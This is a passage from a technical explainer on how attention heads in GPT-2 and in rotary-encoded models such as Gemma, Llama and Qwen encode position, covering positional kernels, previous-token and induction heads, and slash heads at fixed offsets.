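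The variance at position 1,023 is probably small simply because training provided almost no signal for changing that position's vector. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the last position has no next token to predict in training, and no later query can attend to it. Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this in head 0. Without the division by σ, the position-to-position curves for queries at positions 1,019 to 1,022 nearly coincide, while the curve for position 1,023 is flat and close to zero.

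### How far the split can be trusted

The six terms add up exactly to the score, apart from constants that don't affect the softmax. The terms named after position also depend on the token, because each contains σⱼ, the standard deviation of the sum of the key's token embedding and position vector. The same position therefore counts for less when the token there has a long embedding. To account for this, Kamoda and colleagues drew the position-to-position curve three times, using the average, largest and smallest σ across the vocabulary.

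The size of the problem depends on the query's position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that at a fixed position the divisor varies by about 20 percent in either direction from token to token. This variation has no effect on a positional score of 0 but a large effect on a high one. For the query token "the", the earlier post estimates that the positional score at the query's own position is about 0 at position 500 and about 5 at position 1,000. The post puts the variation at only 15 percent, but even that could change the score at position 1,000 by 0.75, enough to double a key's weight. Kamoda and colleagues' main example, at position 500, is therefore close to where the division causes the least trouble.

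The query's divisor, σᵢ, is the same for every key in a row, but it does not cancel in the softmax because it divides part of each score instead of adding a constant. A query token with a long embedding has a larger σᵢ, which shrinks the four terms that compare query and key. The two key-only terms don't change, so the slope becomes larger relative to the wave.

The slope depends on c, the constant part of the query. In the folded version, c combines the constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries with the one LayerNorm adds in step 4. Kamoda and colleagues note that later models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, have no constants in their linear layers, so their scores can't be divided in the same way. A model that adds position vectors but has no such constants could still have a similar slope. If all token embeddings share a component, its product with the position vectors is the same for every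 query token and can act as a key-only position term.

The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that other early layers take part in detokenization, though they think a 12-layer model may do much of it in the first layer. They say that a preference for near tokens may be apparent from the design alone in a model with ALiBi or rotary encoding. They found that a model without either encoding can learn this preference.

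### Positional kernels

Gibson describes a head's positional preference in one curve by combining all the terms that depend on the key's position. This curve, the positional kernel, is the set of attention weights the head would produce if every token in the text were the same. In the "Jackson" example, the kernel is the third line of the table (0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64).

The definition depends on an additivity assumption, which is that each key is the sum of a part due to its position and a part due to its content. If Pⱼ is the position part and Eⱼ the content part, then

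- the kernel at key j, written κⱼ, is the softmax of qᵢ · Pⱼ / √d over the visible keys;
- the content factor aⱼ is the exponential of qᵢ · Eⱼ / √d;
- the weight of key j is κⱼaⱼ divided by the sum of these products over all visible keys.

Both parts use the full query, which contains a token embedding, a position vector and a constant. The kernel therefore combines three of Kamoda and colleagues' terms: position-to-position, token-to-position and key-only position. The content factor combines the other three. The token-to-position term could make the kernel different for every query token, but Gibson found that the kernel depends only weakly on the query token. This fits the small effect that Kamoda and colleagues measured for that term.

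The additivity assumption is not exactly true in GPT-2, again because of σⱼ. Gibson replaces the key with an approximation that does divide into two parts. With the constants folded in as before, it is

kⱼ ≈ (eⱼ + pᵢ)K / σ(eⱼ + pᵢ) + (pⱼ − pᵢ)K / σ̄ⱼ

The first part is computed as if the key's token were at the query's position, so for a given query it depends only on the token. The second part corrects for the difference between the key's position and the query's. It does not depend on the token, because its divisor, σ̄ⱼ, is the value for a token embedding of medium length at position j.

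At the query's own position, the second part is zero and the first is exact. For keys close by, pⱼ and pᵢ are similar, so the second part is small and a 20 percent error in its divisor matters little. The approximation is therefore most accurate near the query, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention. It also relies on σ hardly changing when a token moves a few places, which holds because the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors are steady.

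To check the approximation, Gibson compared the attention weights from the approximate keys with the true weights at every query position in 100 OpenWebText texts. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) was typically 0.05, so the approximation moved about 5 percent of the attention to the wrong tokens. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes the two sets of patterns as visually indistinguishable. The published check covers heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, but not heads 3, 4 and 7, which attend over the shortest distances and matter most for joining words.

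The first layer contains three types of kernel: some are concentrated on the nearest tokens, some decay slowly, and some are almost uniform over the text. The earlier post describes the slow decay in heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 as roughly exponential over about 50 tokens, like the decay in an ALiBi head. GPT-2's position vectors mark absolute positions, but the kernels tend to keep their shape when the query moves, so at least in the first layer, the heads have largely turned absolute position into distance. The nearly uniform kernels show that the slope and wave in heads 1 and 7 do not produce a strong preference for near tokens in every head.

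Gibson used the kernels to predict which first-layer neurons respond to the general character of a text. The prediction depends on the sum of κⱼaⱼ in the formula above, which normally has to be recalculated for each text. If the content factors are independent and equally variable, the variance of this sum is proportional to the sum of the squared kernel weights. The sum of squares is 0.2 for a kernel spread evenly over 5 tokens and 0.02 for one spread over 50. The sum of κⱼaⱼ is therefore fairly stable in the six slowly decaying heads, and Gibson estimated it from one sample text and reused that value for others.

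With those sums fixed and one kernel shared by all six heads, the parameters determine how much each token in the vocabulary contributes to any neuron in the first feed-forward layer. One neuron, for example, gets positive contributions from "favour", "centre" and "BBC" and negative ones from "favor", "center" and "Texas", so it can separate British and Commonwealth English from American English. The method can find neurons like this one, which the sample text had not activated.

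On 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions of the six heads to such neurons was 0.95. The predictions were worse for unusual texts. On the Bible, which has an abnormal share of very common words such as "the" and "of", they were systematically too low for a neuron that responds to religious writing. The overall result is good evidence that a fixed kernel multiplied by a token factor describes the six heads well. However, this test is less demanding than predicting individual attention weights, because a sum over dozens of tokens can be accurate even when many of its parts are slightly wrong.

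### Extending kernels beyond the first layer

In later layers, the position part of a key can't be computed from the position vectors alone, so the original version of the proposal estimates it by averaging each head's key vectors at each position over about 500 texts. If the average content part is the same at every position, the mean key at position j is Pⱼ plus a constant, which cancels in the softmax. Song and Zhong average the residual stream in the same way.

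To compare heads, the proposal reduces each kernel to an effective token count, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the first few positions. A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a count of m. An ALiBi head with equal content scores has a count of about 4 at slope 1/2 and about 64 at slope 1/32.

The analysis covers all four sizes of GPT-2 and a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. In GPT-2 small, kernels in later layers fall into the same three types as those in the first. The second layer has many broad kernels, while the third and fourth have many that are concentrated on nearby tokens. Three known induction heads in the sixth layer have nearly uniform kernels, as expected for heads that have to find a matching token at any distance.

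The additivity assumption is weaker here than in the first layer, because content is not the same on average at every position. In later layers, many heads attend heavily to the marker at the start of a text, which is why the token count leaves out the opening positions. Later layers may also track positions that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. Suppose a head attends only to tokens in the query's sentence. Sentences end at different places in different texts, so the averaged keys could produce a smooth decay with distance, even though in any one text the attention would stop abruptly at a full stop.

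In the proposal, kernels in later layers are therefore a rule of thumb. The comparison with true attention weights applies only to the first layer, and Gibson leaves extending the decomposition to deeper layers for future work. The token count also doesn't show where the attention falls. It is 1 whether a kernel puts all its weight on the previous token, the token five places back, or the query's own token.

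## How GPT-2's previous-token heads find the previous token

Some of GPT-2's later heads rely on earlier ones that pick out exactly the previous token. According to a 2023 forum post by Yedidia, several early heads in GPT-2 small combine a preference for later tokens with a penalty on tokens that match the query token, and a deeper head sharpens the result.

The heads have names such as L2H2, for layer 2, head 2. Both counts start at 0, so layer 2 is the third layer.

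### What the heads are for

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Elhage and colleagues found that it works together with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If the text so far is "blue kite fell blue", the two heads predict "kite" in three steps:

1. The previous-token head at "kite" attends to "blue" and adds information about it to the residual stream at "kite".
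2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "blue" forms a query from that word. The key at "kite" contains the information copied in step 1, so the two match and "kite" gets a high score.
3. The induction head copies the value at "kite", which makes "kite" more likely as the next token.

Without step 1, the query would match the first "blue" itself, and the head would copy the wrong word. A model with one attention layer has no earlier head to do this shifting, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does very little.

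The procedure works for any tokens, so researchers test for it on random ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that following token's probability. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied this kind of test to GPT-2 small, using 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy.

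Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. Newer experiments add causal evidence for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial sequences from their prompts. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

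Induction does not strictly require a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with position vectors in its residual stream can instead find where the current token last occurred and calculate the next position from that. GPT-2 could use either method. Its known induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 come one layer after L4H11, its sharpest previous-token head, as induction through a previous-token head requires.

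### Ranking the heads

Yedidia ran GPT-2 small on a set of prompts and took the diagonal averages of all 144 heads. In 69 of them, the largest average was at offset 1. A head can meet this criterion while spreading most of its attention elsewhere, so Yedidia ranked the heads by the ratio of the second-largest diagonal average to the largest. A low ratio means that no other offset's average comes close to the one at offset 1.

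According to the post, L3H3's ratio of 0.33 means that the previous token gets about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. This is true if the query's own token gets no attention and the weights fall by the same factor with each further step back. The previous token's share is then 1 minus the ratio, as in the last column. The ratio alone does not establish the claim, because a head that gave 0.15 of its attention to the previous token and 0.05 to each of 17 others would have the same ratio.

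| Head | Second-largest average / largest | Previous token's share under that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| L5H6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| L3H3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| L2H2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| L6H8 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| L7H0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| L2H4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| L1H0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| L3H7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L8H7 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| L3H2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports a much lower direct measurement for L1H0, which gave the previous token only 0.18 of its attention on repeated random tokens. L2H3 and L2H5, which are not on Yedidia's list, gave it 0.30 and 0.33. Random tokens are unlike the text Yedidia used, which may explain part of the gap, but the ranking is clearly not by share of attention.

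### Blurring the position vectors

The obvious way for a head to find the previous token is to compare position vectors. To test whether GPT-2's heads do this, Yedidia divided the model's 1,024 position vectors into groups of ten neighbours and replaced each vector with its group's average, so the positions within each group had identical vectors.

GPT-2's output hardly changed. One prompt contained about a dozen requests to repeat a string exactly, each followed by the correct reply, and ended with a request to repeat "apple orange". The model still gave more than 99 percent of the probability to "apple" or a variant of it, and to "orange" when the two words were swapped. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100.

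The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also stayed almost the same. This is stronger evidence than the output, because two words in a single prompt might happen to fall on either side of a group boundary, while a pattern that covers 50 positions contains many pairs of neighbours with identical vectors. However, the post compares pictures of the patterns before and after by eye and doesn't measure the difference.

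Averaging in groups of ten removes any wave that repeats every ten tokens or so and leaves the slow turns of the helix nearly intact. These three heads evidently do not depend on the weak, fast-changing components outside the helix, which had seemed the most likely source of a sharp previous-token head in GPT-2.

When a reader asked for the same comparison in all 144 heads, Yedidia published the plots and said, after a quick look, that the averaging made little difference to most heads but was important for L0H4 and L0H7. Both are among the short-range heads that may join the pieces of split words. Heads in the first layer receive the position vectors directly, and their only other information about order comes from the mask, so they should be the most vulnerable to the averaging.

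### How the order of tokens survives

Deeper heads can also use what earlier heads have written. Suppose an early head spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens. The position part of its output at position i is then the running average mᵢ of the first i position vectors, and the change from one token to the next is

mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) / i

This is zero only if the new position vector pᵢ equals the average so far, regardless of whether pᵢ equals pᵢ₋₁. For example, let the position vector be a single number that counts from 1. Averaging in groups of ten turns positions 1 to 10 into 5.5 and positions 11 to 20 into 15.5. The running averages at positions 15, 16 and 17 are 8.83, 9.25 and 9.62, so the mask makes the three tokens distinguishable again and restores their order within the group.

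GPT-2's first layer contains suitable heads. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes six that spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, and their averages also shift with each new token. This still requires the slow turns of the helix, because the running average would be constant if all position vectors were the same. That may be why the GPT-2 that Mistry and colleagues trained without position vectors had few or no induction heads, while GPT-2 with blurred vectors copies text normally.

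In another experiment, Yedidia left the position vectors unchanged but blocked every fifth token from attending to the token just before it in the first four layers. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, which shows that L4H11 depends on information that earlier heads pass from one token to the next.

The disruption probably came mainly from the early previous-token heads, although the post cites it as evidence that broad early heads supply the positional information. Blocking the previous token removes what may be most of the output of L2H2 or L3H3, but it changes the output of a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens by only about a hundredth.

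### Measuring position with a repeated token

To see what position information the residual stream contains at a given layer, Yedidia fed GPT-2 a prompt of 1,024 copies of "hello". The token embeddings are all identical, so any difference between two positions must come from the position vectors and what the layers have done with them. Subtracting the average over all positions removes the part due to "hello" and leaves what Yedidia calls the extended positional embeddings. The choice of word hardly matters, and averaging over 100 prompts with different words gives almost the same result.

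Before layer 0, the method returns the position vectors minus their mean. Before layer 2, it returns a different helix. The three main directions of the new helix lie within 8 to 10 degrees of the old ones, so both helices occupy nearly the same space. The new vectors also have only about a third as many entries far from zero, which Yedidia could not explain. A researcher who looked for the original position vectors in the middle of the network would therefore misread the signal there.

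*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* found the same thing for attention to the first token. In deeper layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 0.563 of their attention on average. Swapping the original vectors of the first two positions after the first feed-forward layer left this at 0.557. Swapping the versions that the feed-forward layer had transformed reduced it to 0.035, so the deeper layers evidently use the transformed signal.

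When a prompt repeats one word, every token matches every other, so heads that respond to matches behave abnormally. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the residual stream over 32 sequences of random tokens. It does this for rotary models, which have no position vectors to read, but uses GPT-2's position vectors directly. Song and Zhong instead average over ordinary texts, which requires thousands of them, while Yedidia's method requires one prompt.

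### A rising score and a penalty on matching tokens

Yedidia then looked at L2H2's scores before the mask is applied. Close to the query, the scores rise from each token to the next and keep rising past the query into the tokens that the mask will hide. But the query's own token has a much lower score than its neighbours, which shows up as a dark line along the main diagonal.

Together these features produce a previous-token head. The mask removes the later tokens, which had the highest scores, and the query's own token, on the diagonal, has a low score. This leaves the previous token with the highest score.

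In an invented example, the query is at position 4, the score rises by 1 per token, and the penalty on the query's own token is 4.

| Position of key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (query) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score with the penalty | −3 | −2 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight without the penalty | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with the penalty | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

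The rising score has the same effect as ALiBi's bonus for later keys, and the penalty makes the correction that an ALiBi head would have to learn. L2H2 does not need to compute which position comes before its own, because the causal mask hides every token after the current one.

The penalty depends on content. L2H2 gives a low score to any token whose vector resembles the query's, which always includes the query's own token. This is the reverse of a duplicate-token head. Repeated tokens should therefore disrupt the head. In "she had had enough", the query at the second "had" also penalises the first "had", so the previous token loses its advantage. Yedidia reports that repeated tokens do disturb the previous-token pattern.

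A prompt that repeats one word would be a stricter test. The penalty would apply almost equally to every key and cancel in the softmax, so L2H2 should attend most to the query's own token.

### Why a slope works better than a peak

A head could instead score the previous position highest and the positions on either side lower. On a smooth curve, this separates neighbours poorly because a wave is nearly flat at its peak and steepest halfway between peak and trough.

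The difference is easy to calculate for a circle that makes one turn over the 1,024 positions, which roughly approximates the slow part of the helix. The angle between neighbouring positions is ω = 2π/1024, or 0.00614 radians. The score is a cosine that peaks at a given position if the query points at that position, or a sine that rises through zero there if the query points along the tangent.

| Direction of the query | Difference between neighbours | Value | Factor needed for a difference of 1 |
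|---|---|---|---|
| At the position | 1 − cos ω, about ω²/2 | 0.0000188 | 53,000 |
| Along the tangent | sin ω, about ω | 0.00614 | 163 |

The tangent separates neighbours 2/ω, or about 326, times as well as the peak does. This matters because, as Yedidia notes, token embeddings and the outputs of other heads leak into the directions that contain position. With the peak, a tiny disturbance is enough to give the wrong token the highest score, whereas with the tangent it would have to be about 326 times larger.

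A circle alone would not work in a long text. With a tangent query at position i, the score of position j is proportional to sin ω(j − i). Going back from the query, the score falls for 256 tokens, then rises. Beyond 512 tokens back it is higher than at the query itself, and it peaks at 768, so the head would attend to tokens far back in the text. A helix avoids this problem if the score also rises along its axis, as the linear term makes it do in GPT-2's first layer.

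If L2H2's ratio of 0.33 came from the slope alone, the score would have to rise by about 1.1 per token, since e^(−1.1) is about 0.33. The slow circle could produce that rise only if its contribution were scaled by about 180, which would make the score range from −180 to 180. In head 1 of the first layer, the position-to-position term varies by only about 5 over most positions. L2H2 may therefore get some of its slope from components that change faster than the main helix.

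### L4H11 as a collector of earlier signals

In L4H11's scores, by contrast, the diagonal just below the main one is bright, and the main diagonal is not unusually dark. The previous token therefore gets the most attention because its own score is high, not merely because other tokens are suppressed.

A head can easily raise or lower the score of tokens that resemble the query, since the same vector supplies both query and key. Attending to the previous token requires extra information. Yedidia concludes that L4H11 gets it from earlier heads and names six candidates: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six have the dark main diagonal and attend imprecisely to the previous token. L4H11 combines their signals to attend to it precisely.

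A second averaging experiment supports the division into two kinds of head. Yedidia averaged the extended positional embeddings in groups of ten, either just before layer 2 or just before layer 4. Averaging before layer 2 badly damaged L2H2's pattern, but averaging before layer 4 had little effect on L4H11. L2H2 therefore uses fine differences in position that the first two layers produce, and by layer 4 the information about order has taken some other form.

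Yedidia does not work out what that form is, but a match between tokens would fit the results. If the earlier heads have copied information about "blue" into the residual stream at "kite", L4H11's query at "kite" could describe "blue" and so match the key at "blue". The position signal would then only have to rule out other copies of "blue" further back, so blurring it in groups of ten would do little harm. The head should also work less well when two identical tokens are adjacent, and Yedidia saw a flaw in L4H11's pattern at such a place.

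### Changing the word that GPT-2 copies

If L4H11 supplies information to induction heads, altering its attention should change which word the model copies. Yedidia used another prompt of repeated strings, which ended with a request to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", followed by the beginning of the reply, "ninja". GPT-2 gave the correct next word, "turtle", a probability of 99 percent.

Yedidia then changed L4H11's pattern so that "pirate" attended to "ninja" and doubled the head's output. An induction head that matches on the preceding token should now treat "pirate" as the word after "ninja". The probability of "pirate" rose to 65 percent, and that of "turtle" fell to 26 percent.

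This is direct evidence that L4H11's output can redirect copying. But without the doubling, the probabilities barely changed. Yedidia suggests that later layers also use the output of the earlier previous-token heads, which still pointed to "turtle". If so, L4H11 is one source among several, and its normal contribution may be small. Doubling the output may also have put the model in a state that never occurred in training. The post reports the experiment for only this prompt.

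### Support from other studies

This account of the mechanism comes from one forum post about one small model, and much of the evidence is visual. The only reply to the post is the reader's request for more plots. Yedidia published the code, but no later study appears to have repeated the experiments. But other researchers have confirmed parts of the account while studying other questions.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small turns three capitalised words into an acronym. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an altered prompt and measured how much worse the model predicted each letter. Across 800 acronyms, L4H11, L1H0 and L2H2 were among the heads that carried information from one word to the next. Their attention patterns showed that they were previous-token heads or blurred versions of them.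 This confirms what three of Yedidia's heads do, but not how they find the previous token. Replacing any one of them had only a small effect, which also fits the idea that several heads share the work.

The heads that copy the letters also use position. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that these heads get it mainly from the causal mask's effect on attention, and less from the position vectors. This is a second case in which GPT-2 relies on the mask despite having position vectors.

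*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* gives causal evidence that early heads write position information for later ones. Four heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2 add a second position signal to the residual stream, at least about as strong as the original. Three of the five use the first token to produce this signal. The query's position vector controls how much attention the first token gets, so the head adds a fixed value vector to its output, scaled by an amount that depends on position. The NoPE construction with a marked first token works similarly, except that the number of visible tokens sets the scale.

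Removing this signal from the five heads' outputs raised the loss by 0.0117. Removing the same directions from other layer-1 heads raised it by only 0.0003, and removing random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011. The attention patterns that changed most were in layer 2, which contains L2H2 and L2H4.

Two details fit Yedidia's account less well. First, the second signal lies mostly outside the directions of the original position vectors, whereas Yedidia's two helices occupy nearly the same space. However, one study examined the outputs of single heads at positions 8 to 191, and the other examined the whole residual stream at all 1,024 positions. Second, removing the signal hurt the prediction of numbers most and did not hurt the prediction of later pieces of words, which should depend heavily on the previous token. The signal may therefore serve some purpose other than finding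 the previous token.

### A first-layer head with a true peak

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, in which the first-layer head L0H3 attends to the previous token. The analysis runs the model on position vectors alone, then on token embeddings alone, then on both.

When the query is at position 8, the scores from the position vectors alone peak at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 have the next-highest scores, which are about equal, and the rest are far lower. L2H2 lacks this symmetrical peak. A rising score combined with a penalty on the query's own token would not normally produce equal scores on both sides of the peak. The softmax turns the peak into a weight of nearly 1 on position 7.

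Adding the token embeddings makes the head less precise. The marker at the start of the text then receives a large share of the attention, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each. This is expected in a model that rescales its input before attention, as GPT-2 does, because the position vectors make up a smaller part of the sum once the token embeddings are added. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar head in their two-layer model. It attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

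Another first-layer head in the small model attends most to the token two back. When computed from the position vectors alone, its attention is 0.59 on that token, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back. With the token embeddings added, the head comes closer to taking a weighted average of the last five tokens. Such a head can also contribute to induction. In a correction to their paper, Elhage and colleagues report that two of their induction heads use both the previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

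L0H3 fails at the start of a text. When attention is computed from the position vectors alone, a query at position 1 does not attend to position 0, probably because position 0 always held the start marker in training. Induction also fails there. When the first token of an earlier pair appeared again, the model gave the second token a probability of 0.055 if the pair had occurred at positions 1 and 2, but only 0.0000072 if it had occurred at positions 0 and 1, with no start marker.

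## Rotary encoding and heads that attend at a fixed offset

GPT-2's heads have to compute distance from position vectors, the causal mask and the outputs of earlier heads. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead makes the offset between two tokens part of every attention score in every layer. A head can then attend to the token a fixed number of positions back without using the outputs of other heads, as long as its queries and keys hardly vary from token to token.

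### Rotating queries and keys

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) derives RoPE from the requirement that the dot product of a query and a key depend only on the two tokens and the offset between them. For two-dimensional vectors, the paper shows that rotating the vector at position i by an angle ωi, where ω is constant, meets this requirement.

Suppose that before the rotation the query has length |q| and angle α, and the key has length |k| and angle β. The rotation changes the angles to α + ωi and β + ωj. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is

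|q| |k| cos((α + ωi) − (β + ωj)) = |q| |k| cos(ω(i − j) + α − β)

The positions i and j now appear only as their difference. Moving both tokens 100 places along the text rotates both vectors by the same extra angle, so the angle between them does not change.

In practice, queries and keys have d coordinates, often 128. RoPE splits them into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own frequency. Su and colleagues use the same frequencies as the original transformer's fixed position vectors, so the l-th pair turns by 10000^(−2(l−1)/d) radians per token. With 128 coordinates, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

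The full score is the sum over all pairs:

sᵢⱼ = A₁ cos(ω₁(i − j) + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂(i − j) + φ₂) + …

The amplitude Aₗ is the product of the lengths of the l-th query pair and key pair, divided by √d. The phase φₗ is the angle of the query pair minus the angle of the key pair, both measured before rotation. The frequencies are fixed and the same in every head. The amplitudes and phases depend on the two tokens and on the head's learned query and key matrices. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors or add anything to the residual stream.

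### Why RoPE does not by itself favour near tokens

Su and colleagues also argue that scores decay as the offset grows, which would suit language because distant words tend to be less related. They prove that the size of a score is at most the product of two factors. One depends on the query and key, and the other depends only on the offset and shrinks on average as the offset grows.

An upper bound on the score does not determine the offset at which it peaks. If all the phases are zero and all the amplitudes are equal, the score is proportional to the dot product of two of the 2017 transformer's position vectors and is highest at offset 0. A head can learn other phases. If φₗ = −ωₗn in every pair, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at offset n, so the head gives its highest score to the token n places back.

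*LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the cosine form. When two identical keys are at different distances from the query, either one can score higher, because the scores depend on the amplitudes and phases as well as the distances. The amplitudes and phases come from the content of the query and key, so it is hard to isolate a purely positional part of a rotary score.

### An example with three frequencies

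The table gives the values of three cosines and their sum for a head with frequencies of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, amplitudes of 1, and phases that align the cosines at offset 1.

| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.3 | Frequency 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 2.49 |
| 4 | −0.990 | 0.622 | 0.955 | 0.59 |
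| 7 | 0.960 | −0.227 | 0.825 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2.98 |

The previous token scores 0.51 higher than the tokens on either side of it. The fastest frequency contributes 0.46 of this difference, and the slowest only 0.005. But the fastest frequency also repeats soonest, and its contribution to the score is almost back at its peak at offset 7. The contribution from the frequency of 0.3 is negative there, which keeps the total score down to 1.56.

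Multiplying all the amplitudes by 10 raises the gap from 0.51 to 5.1, so the previous token gets about 163 times the weight of the query's own token. This makes the head a sharp previous-token head in a text of 20 tokens, but it fails in a longer text. All three frequencies are multiples of 0.1, so the pattern nearly repeats every 63 tokens, and the token 64 places back gets 0.86 times the weight of the previous token.

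Adding more frequencies makes such repeats rarer and weaker. The 64 frequencies of a typical head never all realign exactly, but many can nearly realign at some long offsets.

A slash head attends at a fixed offset whatever the text. For the offset to stay fixed, the phase at each frequency must be the same for every pair of tokens. If the phases changed with the words, the head might attend one token back from "cat" and five back from "sat". The amplitudes must also stay fairly steady, because they determine how much each frequency contributes. A slash head therefore needs queries and keys that are nearly constant across tokens before the rotation.

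### Slash heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Cheng and colleagues looked for such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all use rotary encoding. Their 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens came from LongBench v2, a collection of long-document tasks. For each offset from 0 to 4, the table gives the number of heads on their lists whose diagonal average reached the threshold of 0.1.

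| Model | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 77 | 39 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama | 61 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen | 23 | 86 | 43 | 8 | 3 |

The heads at offset 1 make up about 9 percent of all heads in Gemma, 5 percent in Llama and 11 percent in Qwen. They occur from the first layer to the last, whereas GPT-2's sharpest previous-token heads are in its early and middle layers.

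A head can appear in several columns. L0H1, the only Gemma head that passes at offset 4, averages 0.30 at offset 2, 0.20 at offset 3 and 0.10 at offset 4, and also passes at offset 1. It spreads its attention over the last few tokens rather than concentrating on one. Qwen's L1H0 is a clearer case of a longer offset because it passes only at offsets 3 and 4, averaging 0.17 at offset 4.

Few of these heads would meet *WavePrune*'s stricter definition, which requires a weight close to 1 at nearly all positions. The strongest offset-1 head in Qwen has a diagonal average of 0.70, so its weight on the previous token can exceed 0.9 at no more than 78 percent of positions. Gemma's L0H7, with an average of 0.90, comes closer.

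### Replacing the text with random tokens

To rule out an effect of meaning, Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of the same length, drawing each token at random from the model's vocabulary.

The slash patterns survived on random text, and many became stronger. The published figures cover the three strongest offset-1 heads in each model, and average attention to the previous token rose in eight of these nine. It went from 0.33 to 0.75 in Gemma's L13H3 and from 0.66 to 0.90 in Qwen's L13H13. A likely reason is that random text contains few related words further back, whereas in ordinary text such words draw some attention away from the previous token.

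Some heads weakened. For example, the average attention of Qwen's L6H15 at offset 4 fell from 0.114 to 0.049. Most slash heads kept more than half of their original average, so they would still pass a threshold of 0.05.

Reordering a text's tokens separates position from content less disruptively than using random tokens, which produce a kind of text unlike the model's training data. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head positional on a given input if its scores depend only on where the keys are, and symbolic if they depend only on what the keys contain. The test swaps keys between positions and compares the scores before and after. The score at each position stays the same in a purely positional head, while each score moves with its key in a purely symbolic one. Most heads fall in between, so the study gives each head a positional score and a symbolic score, both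 based on cosine similarity and averaged over many inputs.

### Queries and keys that hardly vary

To find out why content matters so little in slash heads, Cheng and colleagues examined the queries and keys before rotation. They stacked the queries of all tokens in a text as the rows of one matrix, and the keys as the rows of another. If every query points in the same direction, each row is a multiple of a single vector, and the matrix has rank one. They measured how close each matrix is to rank one by the share of its total squared size that lies along its strongest direction. This share is 1 for a rank-one matrix, and 1/128 if 128 directions are equally strong.

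In each model, either the queries or the keys had an average share above 0.9 across the slash heads, and the average across all heads was lower. The table gives the shares for two offset-1 heads from each model and for the residual stream each head reads from.

| Head | Queries | Keys | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.343 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.274 |
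| Llama L0H2 | 0.957 | 0.860 | 0.310 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.965 | 0.788 | 0.271 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.171 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.963 | 0.712 | 0.235 |

A rank-one matrix can still have rows of very different lengths, which would change the amplitudes from token to token. Cheng and colleagues found that the lengths varied little, with an average standard deviation of at most 12 percent of the mean.

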